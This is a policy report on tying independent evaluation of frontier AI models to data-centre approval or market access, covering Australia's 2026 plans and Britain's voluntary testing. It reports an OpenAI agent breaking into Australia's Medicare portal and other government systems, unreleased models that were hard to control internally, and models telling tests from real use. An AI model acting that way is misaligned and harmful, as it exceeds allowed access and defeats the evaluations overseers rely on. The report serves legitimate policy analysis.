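# Independent evaluation of frontier AI models as a condition for data-centre approval or market access

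## What it means to make outside evaluation a condition

Third-party evaluation of an AI model is testing of the model, or review of the safety claims made about it, by a body that neither built the model nor answers to the company that did. For the most capable models it has so far been mostly voluntary, and the company chooses the evaluators, the date and much of what they may see. Several governments are now considering making it compulsory indirectly, by withholding something the company needs, such as approval for a data centre or permission to sell a model in their country, unless an evaluation has taken place. Some rules of this kind are already law, while others exist only as bills, consultation papers or suggestions.

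### Frontier models and the buildings they run in

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. General-purpose means that one model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. A rule has to put a number on "near". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, includes systems no more than a year behind the best. The European Union's AI Act uses training computation as a proxy, and presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

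To train a model, a developer passes very large amounts of text, images and other data through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between them when the network makes mistakes. Those strengths are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Running it to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference both need large numbers of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. It adds that recent gains have come increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from extra computing at the time of use. A data centre that never trains a model from scratch may therefore still make a model considerably more capable, which complicates any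 rule that applies only to "training" sites.

The frontier developer, meaning the company that trains the model, often does not own the data centre. In Abilene, Texas, for example, the site belongs to Lancium, a company that prepares land with a power supply. Crusoe built eight data centres there for Oracle and OpenAI, according to Baxtel's directory entry *Crusoe*. AIM Research's *Crusoe Begins Phase Two of $15 Billion AI Data Center Buildout* reported that Oracle signed a 15-year lease. Oracle also owns the chips, which OpenAI uses, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. An authority that wrote an evaluation duty into the building permit would be dealing with Lancium or Crusoe, neither of which has the model. They would have to pass the duty to Oracle through its lease, and Oracle would have to pass it to OpenAI.

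### Tests, audits and assurance

A capability test measures what a model can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from the first years of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes several methods. Evaluators can run large sets of questions and let software mark the answers. They can give the model tools and a task with many steps, such as finding a hidden piece of text in a target computer system. Specialists can probe the model by hand, which gives more depth but less breadth. Evaluators can also compare people who have the model's help with people who have only an internet search, to see whether the model makes a dangerous task easier. The institute estimated that a quick automated round would take one to two weeks, including the report, and that the most thorough round would take several weeks.

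An evaluation can test what a model is able to do or whether its safeguards work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, treats these as separate stages, in which a developer first tests the model's capabilities and, if they cross a danger threshold, adds protections and then assesses whether they work. A model might be able to help with a cyberattack but reliably refuse to, so a government that requires "an evaluation" without specifying which kind could get a reassuring result about one when it needed to know about the other.

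An audit is broader than a test. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An auditor might look at how well the company guards its weights, or whether its safety staff come under pressure to sign off before a launch date. Questioning the model cannot reveal either. Evaluation, audit and monitoring are meant to provide assurance, which is evidence that lets an outsider rely on the developer's safety claims. The degree of assurance depends largely on how much the outsider could see.

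UK AISI wrote in an early post that the science was too young for evaluation to serve as certification, that is, as a confident statement that a system is safe. The field has grown since then, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the world. It also notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Given these limits, a government wording a condition can realistically require that a competent outsider examine the model and that someone act on the findings, but nobody yet knows how to design a test that a model could "pass" to show that it is safe.

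Government institutes, private evaluators and academic groups can all count as third parties. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Government institutes can also draw on national-security knowledge that private firms lack. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep pace with the technology, and they favour private auditors under public supervision. Private evaluators, however, depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Most outside evaluators, including academic groups, have only the access an ordinary user has.

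The definition also includes some odd cases. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems, and a rival is outside the developer's control but has an interest in the result. The Frontier Model Forum lists "supplementation" as one function of third-party assessment, in which outsiders add expertise or staff to the developer's own testing. This can be useful, but it does little to check the developer's claims, and a loosely written condition would accept it.

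### The four parts of a condition

A government that makes outside evaluation a condition must decide whom the condition binds, what evidence that party must produce, who judges the evidence, and what the government will refuse if the evidence is missing.

Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whom regulation should bind. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. Rules for data centres could also bind the operator of the building. Australia has proposals for both data centres and developers. *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, sets out requirements for large data centres on matters such as energy and water, and separately lists "conditions for AI training", which include security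 and safety. *Nine governments, one rulebook*, a note by the law firm Clayton Utz, reports that the federal government intends to legislate in early 2027. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health-statistics service, the government also announced plans for duties on frontier developers, including third-party model evaluation.

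The evidence can range from a promise to a full audit report, but timing limits the choice. When a planning authority considers a new data centre, the models that will run there usually do not exist yet, so the authority cannot ask for their test results. It can look at the developer's record with earlier models, or make approval depend on a commitment to later evaluation. This gives some support to Ball and Ramakrishnan's preference for rules about companies, at least where approval comes years before the model.

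The body that evaluates a model need not be the one that decides whether its risks are acceptable. An institute may report that a model can find serious software flaws, and a minister or regulator then has to decide whether that is acceptable. The EU's procedure for its most capable class of models keeps the decision with the regulator. A developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the extra duties stay in place unless the Commission accepts the argument.

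The government may withhold the building permit, the grid connection or the right to sell, or it may withhold only an optional benefit. The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* suggests an optional training permit under which a company would pay a fee, respect an opt-out for Australian rights holders and meet "other conditions of national interest". In return, the company would get protection from copyright claims over its training and help in obtaining power sooner. Outside evaluation could be one of those conditions, though the proposal is mainly about copyright. A company that declined the permit would lose only these benefits, so the government could ask for no more than they are worth to the company.

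### Site conditions and market conditions

A site condition is a requirement for a data centre to get approval, a grid connection or priority. A market condition is a requirement for a model to go on offer, or stay on offer, in a country. For example, a developer might train a model in country A, in a building owned by a firm from country B, and sell access to customers in country C. The table lists what each of these three governments could refuse. It leaves out the developer's home country, which can regulate its companies by ordinary law whatever the others do.

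| Stage | A, the host country | B, home of the building's owner | C, the customer country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning and construction | Approval, grid connection, priority for power | Its firm's freedom to build or rent out abroad | Nothing yet |
| Training | Permission to keep operating, if A reserved that right | Its firm's freedom to go on renting to this developer | Nothing yet |
| Use by the developer's own staff | Permission to keep operating, while the model runs in A | As above | Usually nothing |
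| Sale | Permission to keep operating, if the building also serves customers | As above | Entry to C's market, and later the right to stay on offer |

A's position is strongest before construction, though a developer refused at that stage loses only a plan, which it can take to another country. Once the chips are installed, the developer has more to lose, but A would have to be willing to shut down a working facility that supports local jobs and contracts. It could do so cleanly only if the original approval gave it that right. A's demands also apply only within its borders, so a developer can copy the model's weights to a data centre elsewhere and continue there.

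C has the opposite problem. Its rule covers every model sold there, even those trained in countries that require no evaluation. But the rule starts to apply late, and a developer can avoid it by not selling there. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, an analysis of 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, notes that companies have sometimes delayed models in the EU and UK or not released them there at all. Ownership of the building gives B little leverage, because B can put pressure on the landlord, but the landlord has no model to hand over for testing.

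One country can be both A and C, as Australia would be if it hosted training and bought the resulting services. It could then impose a site condition and a market condition on the same developer, and require different evidence for each at different times.

### Models that stay inside the company

The difference between data-centre approval and market access as conditions matters most for models that a company uses but does not sell. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) use the term "internal deployment" for a system that is working and producing value, but only within the organisation that built it. They trace the gap in current rules to habits from product regulation, where development comes first, the risk comes from outside use, and duties begin when the product enters the market.

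There is good evidence that such models exist and that they matter. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking-related abilities that was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the Axios reporter Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources say that the models have been difficult to contain or control in internal tests, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are unnamed, and the size of the gap rests on their word, but there is separate evidence that strong unreleased models exist.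 An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Anthropic told Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said that it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Internal use can also be riskier than public use of the same model. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code or start training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had warned that companies without systematic tests before internal use would tend to discover problems through failures, though it admitted that outsiders could only speculate.

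A market condition can miss all of this, because the developer need never put anything on sale. How far EU law avoids this problem is disputed. The Commission's guidance counts internal use as "placing on the market" if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the Union. The recital of the Act that Mishcon de Reya reproduces goes further, saying that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but it also leaves out models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. That exclusion seems to describe an AI company using its best model to build the next one. Kwon and Casper think such work should not be exempt, because it is commercial product development and the model is already in service. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, likewise reads the exclusion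 as covering only what happens before any deployment, internal or external, though it sees remaining uncertainty about general-purpose models. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. Even after a favourable ruling, C in the example above would face a practical difficulty, because the developer's staff are using the model in A.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of rapid AI progress, raises a sharper objection to relying on release. It argues that if a model is capable of seizing control, intervention at public release will probably come too late. Delay could also widen the gap between what companies have and what the public has seen, leaving society less time to understand the technology and react. One can doubt the takeover scenario and still accept the second concern, because a market condition that delays a release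 does not by itself stop the company's own staff from using the model in the meantime.

A site condition could apply earlier, while the model is still in training. UK AISI suggested testing a model during training if it exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks, and A could require a similar test for continued operation. Computing power would be a simpler trigger. The EU already requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching its compute threshold, or of learning that it will, and a host country could require the same notice even if the developer does not plan to sell anything. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators cannot demand information about internal models because they do not know which models exist. This is an obstacle for C, but a host country would at least know about the data centre, because a very large one is hard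 to hide. Epoch AI, for example, tracks the growth of the Abilene site through satellite images and regulatory filings.

Even if A knows where the chips are, it still has to find out what runs on them. The operator may be unable to say, and the developer may keep changing the model after the evaluators have left, since internal systems have no release date after which they stay fixed. A would also have to decide whether its condition covers models trained abroad. A developer that disliked the rule could train a model in another country, send the finished weights to A, and have its staff use the model there.

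## Australia: data-centre standards and duties for frontier developers

Australia has no law that requires a frontier developer to open its models to outside evaluation. The federal government plans to introduce one in early 2027 that would also set energy and water standards for large data centres. The plan initially covered only data centres, and the government added evaluation in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent had broken into government systems. The evaluation duty would apply to the companies that make models, while most of the data-centre standards would apply to whoever builds or runs the site. The law could include both without making any data centre's approval depend on an evaluation.

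### From voluntary expectations to a planned law

Until 2026 the government dealt with AI mainly through general laws on matters such as privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety. In 2025 it dropped plans for a dedicated AI Act like the EU's, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government again preferred existing law and voluntary guidance.

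In March 2026 the Australian government published Expectations for data centres, which have no legal force. In them, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources asks companies to put Australia's national interest first, support the energy transition, use water responsibly, invest in local skills and jobs, and strengthen local research. In return it offers to "prioritise projects in the regulatory approval processes". A company that ignores the Expectations can still apply for approval, but without that priority. The department mentions security and compliance with privacy law, but none of the five expectations is about testing the models that will run in the data centres. The "AI infrastructure developers" in the document's full title are companies that build data centres, and they may have no role in developing models.

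The value of this priority depends on who grants the approvals, and the states hold much of that power. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says that New South Wales treats a large data centre as a "state significant development", Victoria commonly sends major proposals to a minister, and South Australia uses a procedure for essential infrastructure. The federal department could only discuss with the states how their procedures might reflect the Expectations.

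On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in a speech at the University of Sydney that the government would make such requirements compulsory. *AI in Australia's interests*, a media release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, calls the new rules the Australian Standards for AI and describes them as building on the Expectations. According to the law firm Maddocks, operators would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to it, and cut their consumption when the grid is under strain. The government also set up an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) to develop the Standards.

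The July announcement already covered slightly more than buildings. *AI in Australia's interests*, the governing Australian Labor Party's version, describes one framework for large data centres and AI training. Austrade's *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment*, written for foreign investors, promises faster approvals and a simpler way to verify compliance with "energy, water, safety and other requirements". "Safety" here could mean anything from fire protection to model testing. In *From Principles to Power Points*, the lawyers Mansour, Thomas and colleagues (2026) took the speech as a clear signal that access to the Australian market would come with conditions.

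Later that month, Rowland, Wells and fellow ministers listed their safety measures in *AI Consumer safety priorities*: a "digital duty of care" for AI companies, privacy reform, work on workplace and consumer protection, and a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. They noted that the Australian AI Safety Institute (Australian AISI) had begun testing frontier systems, but did not propose making evaluation compulsory or requiring developers to cooperate with the institute.

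National Cabinet, in which the Prime Minister meets the heads of the state and territory governments, endorsed the plan on 26 August. The nine governments' agreement was narrower than the federal programme. It covered support for skills and consistent mandatory standards for energy, water and land use, which would add to state planning rules without replacing them. The federal government separately confirmed that its legislation would include conditions "associated with delivering AI training". Clayton Utz could not tell from the available information what this meant, and warned clients that it might extend the framework beyond physical infrastructure.

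### The September consultation paper

PM&C held a public consultation from 18 September to 9 October. *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* (2026) invited comments on energy, water, project locations, effects on communities, workforce skills, and the thresholds at which requirements should apply. It does not list model safety as a topic, although it describes the consultation as covering AI training as well as data centres.

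For large data centres, the paper proposes requirements under five headings: energy, water, costs to consumers and communities, local engagement, and skills. Jordan Mills (2026) reports in *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW*, an article for the news site Auton AI News, that the requirements would depend on size. A data centre below 30 megawatts (MW) would be exempt. Between 30 and 100 MW, it would face baseline requirements on energy and water. Above 100 MW, it would also face heavier obligations on community engagement and workforce development. These heavier obligations would also apply to a portfolio that reaches 150 MW in total, so a company with three 60 MW sites would face them even though each site is below 100 MW.

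These thresholds make sense for electricity and water rules, but they would be a crude way to select models for evaluation. A 120 MW site might run banking software and online shops, while a 25 MW site might host the final stages of training for a very capable model. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) describes the framework as covering data centres of 30 MW or more and also entities that carry out high-capacity training in Australia. That suggests a separate trigger for training, but the government has not settled what it would be.

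The paper's separate "Conditions for AI training" cover security and safety, investment in local capability and research, and support for people in the creative and media sectors. On security and safety, Jordan Mills reports that frontier training operations in Australia could face minimum expectations, including a requirement to disclose "reportable AI incidents" to Australian authorities. International Business Times makes the stronger claim that organisations "authorized" to carry out large-scale training would operate under binding baselines. "Authorized" would imply some kind of licence, but in September the government was still only asking for views.

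Neither account mentions independent evaluation. Incident reporting provides a different kind of evidence, because an authority learns from the company that something has already gone wrong. An independent evaluator might find the same weakness before anyone exploits it, and would not depend on the company to recognise it as an incident.

The department also had reasons not to make the conditions too demanding. The first subheading on training presents it as a benefit to Australia's security and safety, and the introduction argues that the country must not miss out on data-centre investment. PM&C wants Australia to become the "infrastructure partner for our region". Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) reported in September that the government wanted frontier training to take place in the country. A government that believes hosting frontier training improves its security will be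 reluctant to reject a developer because an evaluation is missing.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service Portal, a website with data about Australia's public health insurance, and into three other government systems. iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* reported that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. Albanese called the direct effects minor and said the clear indication was that the agent had obtained no personal details.

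The delay in telling the government became almost as big an issue as the intrusion. OpenAI found out in August and notified the government in mid-September. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which relays reports from the Guardian and Reuters, adds that the notice was a five-paragraph email to a public inbox, written with the help of AI. OpenAI said the incident was unintentional and later conceded it should have responded better. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in early October and described new internal measures against rogue agents.

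The government learned of the breach only days before it opened the consultation, so it had probably developed the proposals on AI training without knowing about the breach. It then commissioned a rapid review, which PM&C ran with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, the Australian AISI, the country's signals intelligence agency and Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered.

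On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but withheld the review itself. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the reviewers think the breach happened or whether an evaluation beforehand would have revealed the danger.

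Several of the recommendations that the government "accepted in full" commit it only to considering or exploring measures. The third is to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including cases in which a model misbehaves without causing a breach. The fourth is to explore ways to support reporting of incidents and near misses, for example by protecting those who make disclosures. This would be modelled on Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that a company gives them about a cyber incident. Such protection matters if the same law introduces heavy penalties, because a company is less likely to report an incident if it expects the report to be used as evidence against it.

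The eighth recommendation asks the Attorney-General's Department to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, and a separate offence of "failure to prevent" harm. A developer could commit this offence if its model did harm and it had not taken "reasonable steps" to prevent it. The offence could encourage evaluation even without a specific duty to evaluate. If a developer had commissioned outside tests and fixed the problems they found, it would have some evidence of reasonable steps. It would find this much harder to argue if it had ignored a warning from its evaluators.

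### The six duties of 10 November

On the same day, the government announced six duties for frontier developers and a new AI safety regulator to enforce them. Developers would have to keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, identify and manage serious risks, and quickly notify the government of incidents. They would also have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain and publish safety and security frameworks, and adapt as standards change.

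These are plans, and there was no bill when ministers announced them. Reports differ on how firm the plans are. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, writes that the government would "consider" the six obligations. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Jordan Mills, 2026) describes a commitment to put them into the Standards legislation, although its headline makes them sound like law already. Information Age reports that the government plans to legislate "strong mandatory safety and security protections". These accounts suggest that the bill will probably include some version of the evaluation duty, but that its wording is undecided.

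The wording will matter because one version of the duty requires developers to *allow* independent evaluation, while another requires them to *submit* their models to it. Under a duty to allow, developers need not act until an evaluator asks, so the number of evaluations would depend on the evaluator's budget and priorities. Under a duty to submit, developers would have to offer each model the law covers for evaluation without waiting to be asked, perhaps before release. Neither version requires a model to achieve a particular result. A developer could receive an alarming report and still have complied with this duty, although the separate duty to manage serious risks might then oblige it to act.

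Jordan Mills describes the model involved in the breach as an internal one, so a law that covered only models on offer to Australian customers might miss the kind of system that caused the government to act. Data-centre approval would not have helped either if the model was running in another country. The duty to maintain security controls "across all stages of development and deployment" suggests an intention to regulate models before release, but the announced duty on evaluation refers only to the companies' "models". When a reporter asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly.

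### Would a data centre's approval depend on evaluation?

Under the plans published so far, Australia would not make independent evaluation a condition for data-centre approval. The government intends to make it a separate duty on frontier developers, in the same legislation as the data-centre standards. The reported conditions for training in Australia include security and safety expectations and incident reporting, but not evaluation. The table compares the three parts of the planned law.

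| | Large data centres | AI training in Australia | Frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must comply | Operators and builders of sites | Companies that carry out large-scale training in Australia | Companies that develop the most sophisticated models |
| What brings them under the rules | 30 MW, with more duties above 100 MW or for a 150 MW portfolio | Not settled | Not settled |
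| Main demands | Energy, water, costs, community engagement, skills | Security and safety baseline, incident reports, local investment, support for creative sectors | Six duties, including independent evaluation |
| Likely means of enforcement | Grid connection, alongside state planning approval | Not settled | Penalties imposed by a new regulator |
| Status in November 2026 | Consultation proposal | Consultation proposal | Ministerial announcement |

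If evaluation were a condition of data-centre approval, the government could refuse or delay a project until the developer agreed to be evaluated. Under the November plan, a developer that refused evaluation would face a penalty but could keep its data centre. It is also unclear whether the plan makes evaluation a condition of market access, because ministers have spoken of penalties but have not said that the regulator could take a model off the Australian market.

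The bill could still connect the parts, most simply by adding evaluation to the conditions for AI training, so that a company could train in Australia only if it gave evaluators access to the resulting models. This would put the duty on the party that has the model. But it would cover very little at first, because the AI investment now reaching Australia is for inference, according to Good Ancestors, the organisation behind the training permit discussed below. The condition would not apply to a developer that trained in Texas and sold to customers in Sydney, so the general duty on frontier developers would have to cover most cases.

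Model evaluation could also be tied to grid connection. Clayton Utz expects the government to enforce the energy standards by making compliance a precondition for the agreements that connect a data centre to the transmission network. New South Wales has said it will legislate for this, and its transmission company already applies some of the requirements. A network company can judge whether a contract for new wind or solar supply is adequate, but it is not competent to judge a model. It would need a certificate from the regulator, and at the time of connection the certificate could cover little more than the developer's promises and past record. Clayton Utz also advises foreign investors to take the Standards into account when they plan for foreign investment review. Considering model evaluation in that review would at least put it before a body that is used to weighing national security.

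Any such link would require a decision on how the duties pass from landlord to tenant. The law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* lists the division of obligations between companies that build data centres and the large cloud companies that rent them among the unresolved issues. For energy obligations, the division mostly determines who pays, but it could determine whether an evaluation condition works at all, because the builder does not have the tenant's model.

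The states would be a further obstacle. In August they agreed to standards on the physical effects of data centres, and their own policies have a similar focus. The Victorian Government's *The Sustainable Data Centre Action Plan* (2026), for example, groups its requirements under land use, energy, water and jobs. States may also resist a federal condition they dislike, as some did over energy. W.Media's *Australian AI data centre framework faces state split over renewable requirements* (2026) reported that Queensland and the Northern Territory opposed parts of the framework at a meeting of energy ministers on 28 July. The federal energy minister had maintained that the Commonwealth could override unwilling states, which Clayton Utz thought uncertain. By the end of August the Commonwealth no longer insisted on renewable power alone. A federal duty on developers avoids this problem because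 it does not need state planners to enforce it.

### Who would do the evaluating

Officials told reporters that the Australian AISI would carry out the independent assessments. The institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and has A$29.9 million in funding. According to *Keep Australians safe*, the department created it to monitor and test emerging AI capabilities, share its findings and advise existing regulators. It has no enforcement powers. Under the November plan, the institute would examine the model and the new regulator would decide on penalties, which keeps the technical judgement separate from the legal one.

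By July the institute had started testing frontier systems, set up research partnerships with the national science agency CSIRO, and finished a project with the Gradient Institute on the risks of many AI systems interacting. It also works with an international network of institutes on measurement and evaluation. This is a respectable start for a new body, but examining every important release by several companies would be a much larger task, particularly if the law also covers internal models, which change constantly.

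The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked whether enough people can do the work. It wants the government to set "clear capability requirements" for those who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" Ministers have named the institute as the evaluator but have not said how many specialists it will hire, or whether it could pass some of the work to private evaluators or rely on tests by a foreign institute. Relying on foreign tests would avoid duplication, but Australia would need to know what the foreign institute had been allowed to see and whether the developer had changed the model since the tests.

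The institute answers to none of the developers, so it meets the usual definition of a third party, but its parent department also offers data-centre investors priority in approvals. If an evaluation reflected badly on a company about to build a very large site, officials in that department would have reasons to want a more favourable result. A statutory right to publish, or to report directly to the regulator, would reduce the pressure on the institute, but the announcement leaves open whether it will have one.

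*Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a paper from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, recommends that the institute concentrate on national-security evaluations. It separately recommends that Australia trade data-centre approvals for guaranteed access to models. The narrower mission would suit a small staff and cover risks such as cyberattacks, but it might leave out harms that have little to do with national security, which someone else would then have to examine.

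The duties apply to developers of "the most sophisticated" models, but no threshold in computing power, capability or revenue defines which models those are. It is also unclear whether the law covers a developer because it trains models in Australia, because it sells them there, or because its systems can affect Australians from abroad. Evaluators do not yet know whether they would get more access than an ordinary customer, or whether they would get access to a model before its release.

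The size of the penalties is also unknown, though ministers have promised that they will be significant. For comparison, Australia's privacy law allows penalties of up to 50 million Australian dollars for serious and repeated breaches. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that the companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough", and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. In a partial response, the government has agreed to consider changes to the criminal law. Walsh's objection is also an argument for site conditions, since delaying a large data centre by several months could cost a developer more than a fine that a court would be willing to impose.

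### Good Ancestors' training permit

The most detailed proposal for attaching conditions to training in Australia came before the Prime Minister's speech. In June 2026 the chief executive of Good Ancestors proposed an optional training permit in The Strategist. A company with the permit would get copyright protection and help with power. In return, it would pay a fee into general government revenue, let Australian rights holders opt out and meet "other conditions of national interest", which the article does not specify. It would also have to comply with the data-centre Expectations.

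The copyright protection would not entitle the company to bypass paywalls and similar barriers, so publishers could still sell access to the material behind them. The help with power is meant to shorten "time to power", the wait before a new site has electricity.

Creators would receive money from a separate fund, modelled on the scheme that compensates Australian authors when public libraries lend their books. The government would not have to work out which songs or novels were in a particular training set before paying anyone. Good Ancestors sees this separation as an advantage over the British debate, which mixed the question of what a dataset contains with the questions of how people opt out and who gets paid.

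The case for the permit depends on the claim that copyright is the main obstacle to frontier training in Australia. Training uses material from all over the world, and no combination of licences covers it all, so a company that signed every available agreement could still be sued by a rights holder it had failed to identify. If copyright is the main obstacle, the permit would be valuable to developers, and the government could ask for quite a lot in exchange. The article also says that companies are ready to meet the Expectations, but it advocates the scheme and provides no independent evidence of how much they would pay or accept.

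The article does not propose independent evaluation, but the government could add it to the permit fairly easily. It could require the developer to notify the Australian AISI before a large training run, give the institute access to the model at agreed points, and respond to its findings. The permit would bind the developer rather than the data centre's owner, and it would apply during training, when there is a model to examine. A developer that broke its promises could lose the permit for its next training run.

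The permit would also have weaknesses as a safety measure. It would not affect models trained abroad, and the developers with the most to hide might be the least likely to apply. Good Ancestors itself points out that companies could go to Canada or Japan, or expand in the United States, where early court rulings have tended to treat AI training as fair use. Adding conditions to the permit would make those countries more attractive.

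A more immediate difficulty is that the government's position on copyright seems to rule out the permit's main benefit to companies. White & Case summarises the July announcement as saying that companies cannot use Australian works for training unless the artist controls the use, including the price. Under the permit, a company could use a work unless its owner objected, and the owner would not set the price. Good Ancestors replies that more creators would get more money this way than from direct licensing. It argues that if the training goes to another country, Australian creators may get little or nothing and have no way to opt out. That may be true, but artists would still have to give up a right that the Prime Minister has just promised to protect. If the government kept that promise in full, the permit would offer companies only faster access to power, and they would accept fewer conditions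 in return.

### Objections to the wider plan

Most of the opposition to the Standards has little to do with model testing. Peter Hannam's article *Massive loophole* (2026), in the energy publication Renew Economy, reported doubts about whether the consultation paper would make data centres run on renewable power and keep their emissions down. The retreat on renewables in August lends those doubts some support. They also matter to anyone who wants to add evaluation to the site conditions, because energy, water, land and jobs already compete for attention there and, unlike evaluation, have organised constituencies in every state.

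Albanese has tried to reassure investors that the rules will be limited. International Business Times quotes him as saying it was "not our goal to try and legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia might then miss out on investment altogether. He presented consistent rules and quicker approvals as the benefit to companies. The November duties are harder to justify to companies on these grounds, because a developer gets no faster approval for allowing an evaluation. The government could offer faster approval, as it did with the Expectations, but that would be an incentive, which the developer could decline.

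Simon Kriss, the chief executive of Sovereign Australia AI, which is building its own language model, told Mediaweek that the Australian AISI risked becoming a "toothless tiger" if the country bought all its AI from overseas. Kriss has a commercial interest in Australia buying local AI, and he made the remark before the government proposed the evaluation duty. A regulator that could impose penalties would address part of his criticism, but the institute would still have no physical control over a model whose weights are in another country. A foreign developer might also rather pay a penalty than open an unreleased model to a government it does not depend on.

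Two parliamentary inquiries had deadlines in November, before the government was due to introduce its bill. The Senate's Environment and Communications References Committee, due to report on 16 November, was examining the effects of AI and data centres. The Joint Select Committee on AI, due to report on 30 November, had a much broader task. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) lists the committee's main concerns as productivity, barriers to adoption, local AI capability and jobs, and notes that its remit also includes national security and the adequacy of existing law. The joint committee questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

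Evidence to the Senate inquiry also raised doubts about how well planning authorities would resist pressure from companies. The Point's *Developer's legal threat saw NSW officials bypass consultation on data centre development* reports evidence alleging that New South Wales planning officials skipped consultation with key agencies on a proposed data centre and gas-fired power station after the company behind the project threatened legal action. If officials gave way on a routine procedural step, they would be poorly placed to hold up a much larger project over a model evaluation that they did not carry out and could not explain in court.

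## Britain: voluntary model testing and the Data Centre Covenant

Britain has had a government institute for testing frontier models since 2023, but no law requires developers to give it access to their models. Australia's government, by contrast, announced a legal duty before it had built much capacity to test. In October 2026 the British government published five tests for data centres, but no law connects them with the institute's work. A House of Commons committee listed the missing legal powers in November. Less than three weeks later the Business Secretary rejected compulsory testing, and the government is seeking an international agreement instead.

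### How the institute gets to see models

UK AISI tests a model before release if the developer agrees to provide it. Developers first promised this access at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes independent testing of leading systems before and after deployment. The institute looks for weaknesses in a model's safeguards and for abilities that could threaten security. The companies use its findings to strengthen their safeguards.

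A developer has good reasons to take part. It gets skilled testing from people with access to government knowledge about hacking and weapons, and it does not have to act on the results. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judge the institute highly effective, crediting it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before deployment and recruiting strong technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. The vulnerability count, which comes from a government department's annual report, is evidence that the testing finds real faults, but it does not measure how many important models reached the public untested.

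No law requires the institute or the developers to disclose which 2026 models the institute saw before release and which it did not. This makes it hard for Parliament to judge how well the voluntary system works, and doubts about it arose early. In 2024 Computer Weekly reported that MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were worried by a Politico report that the institute had failed to get some models for testing before deployment, despite the promises made at Bletchley.

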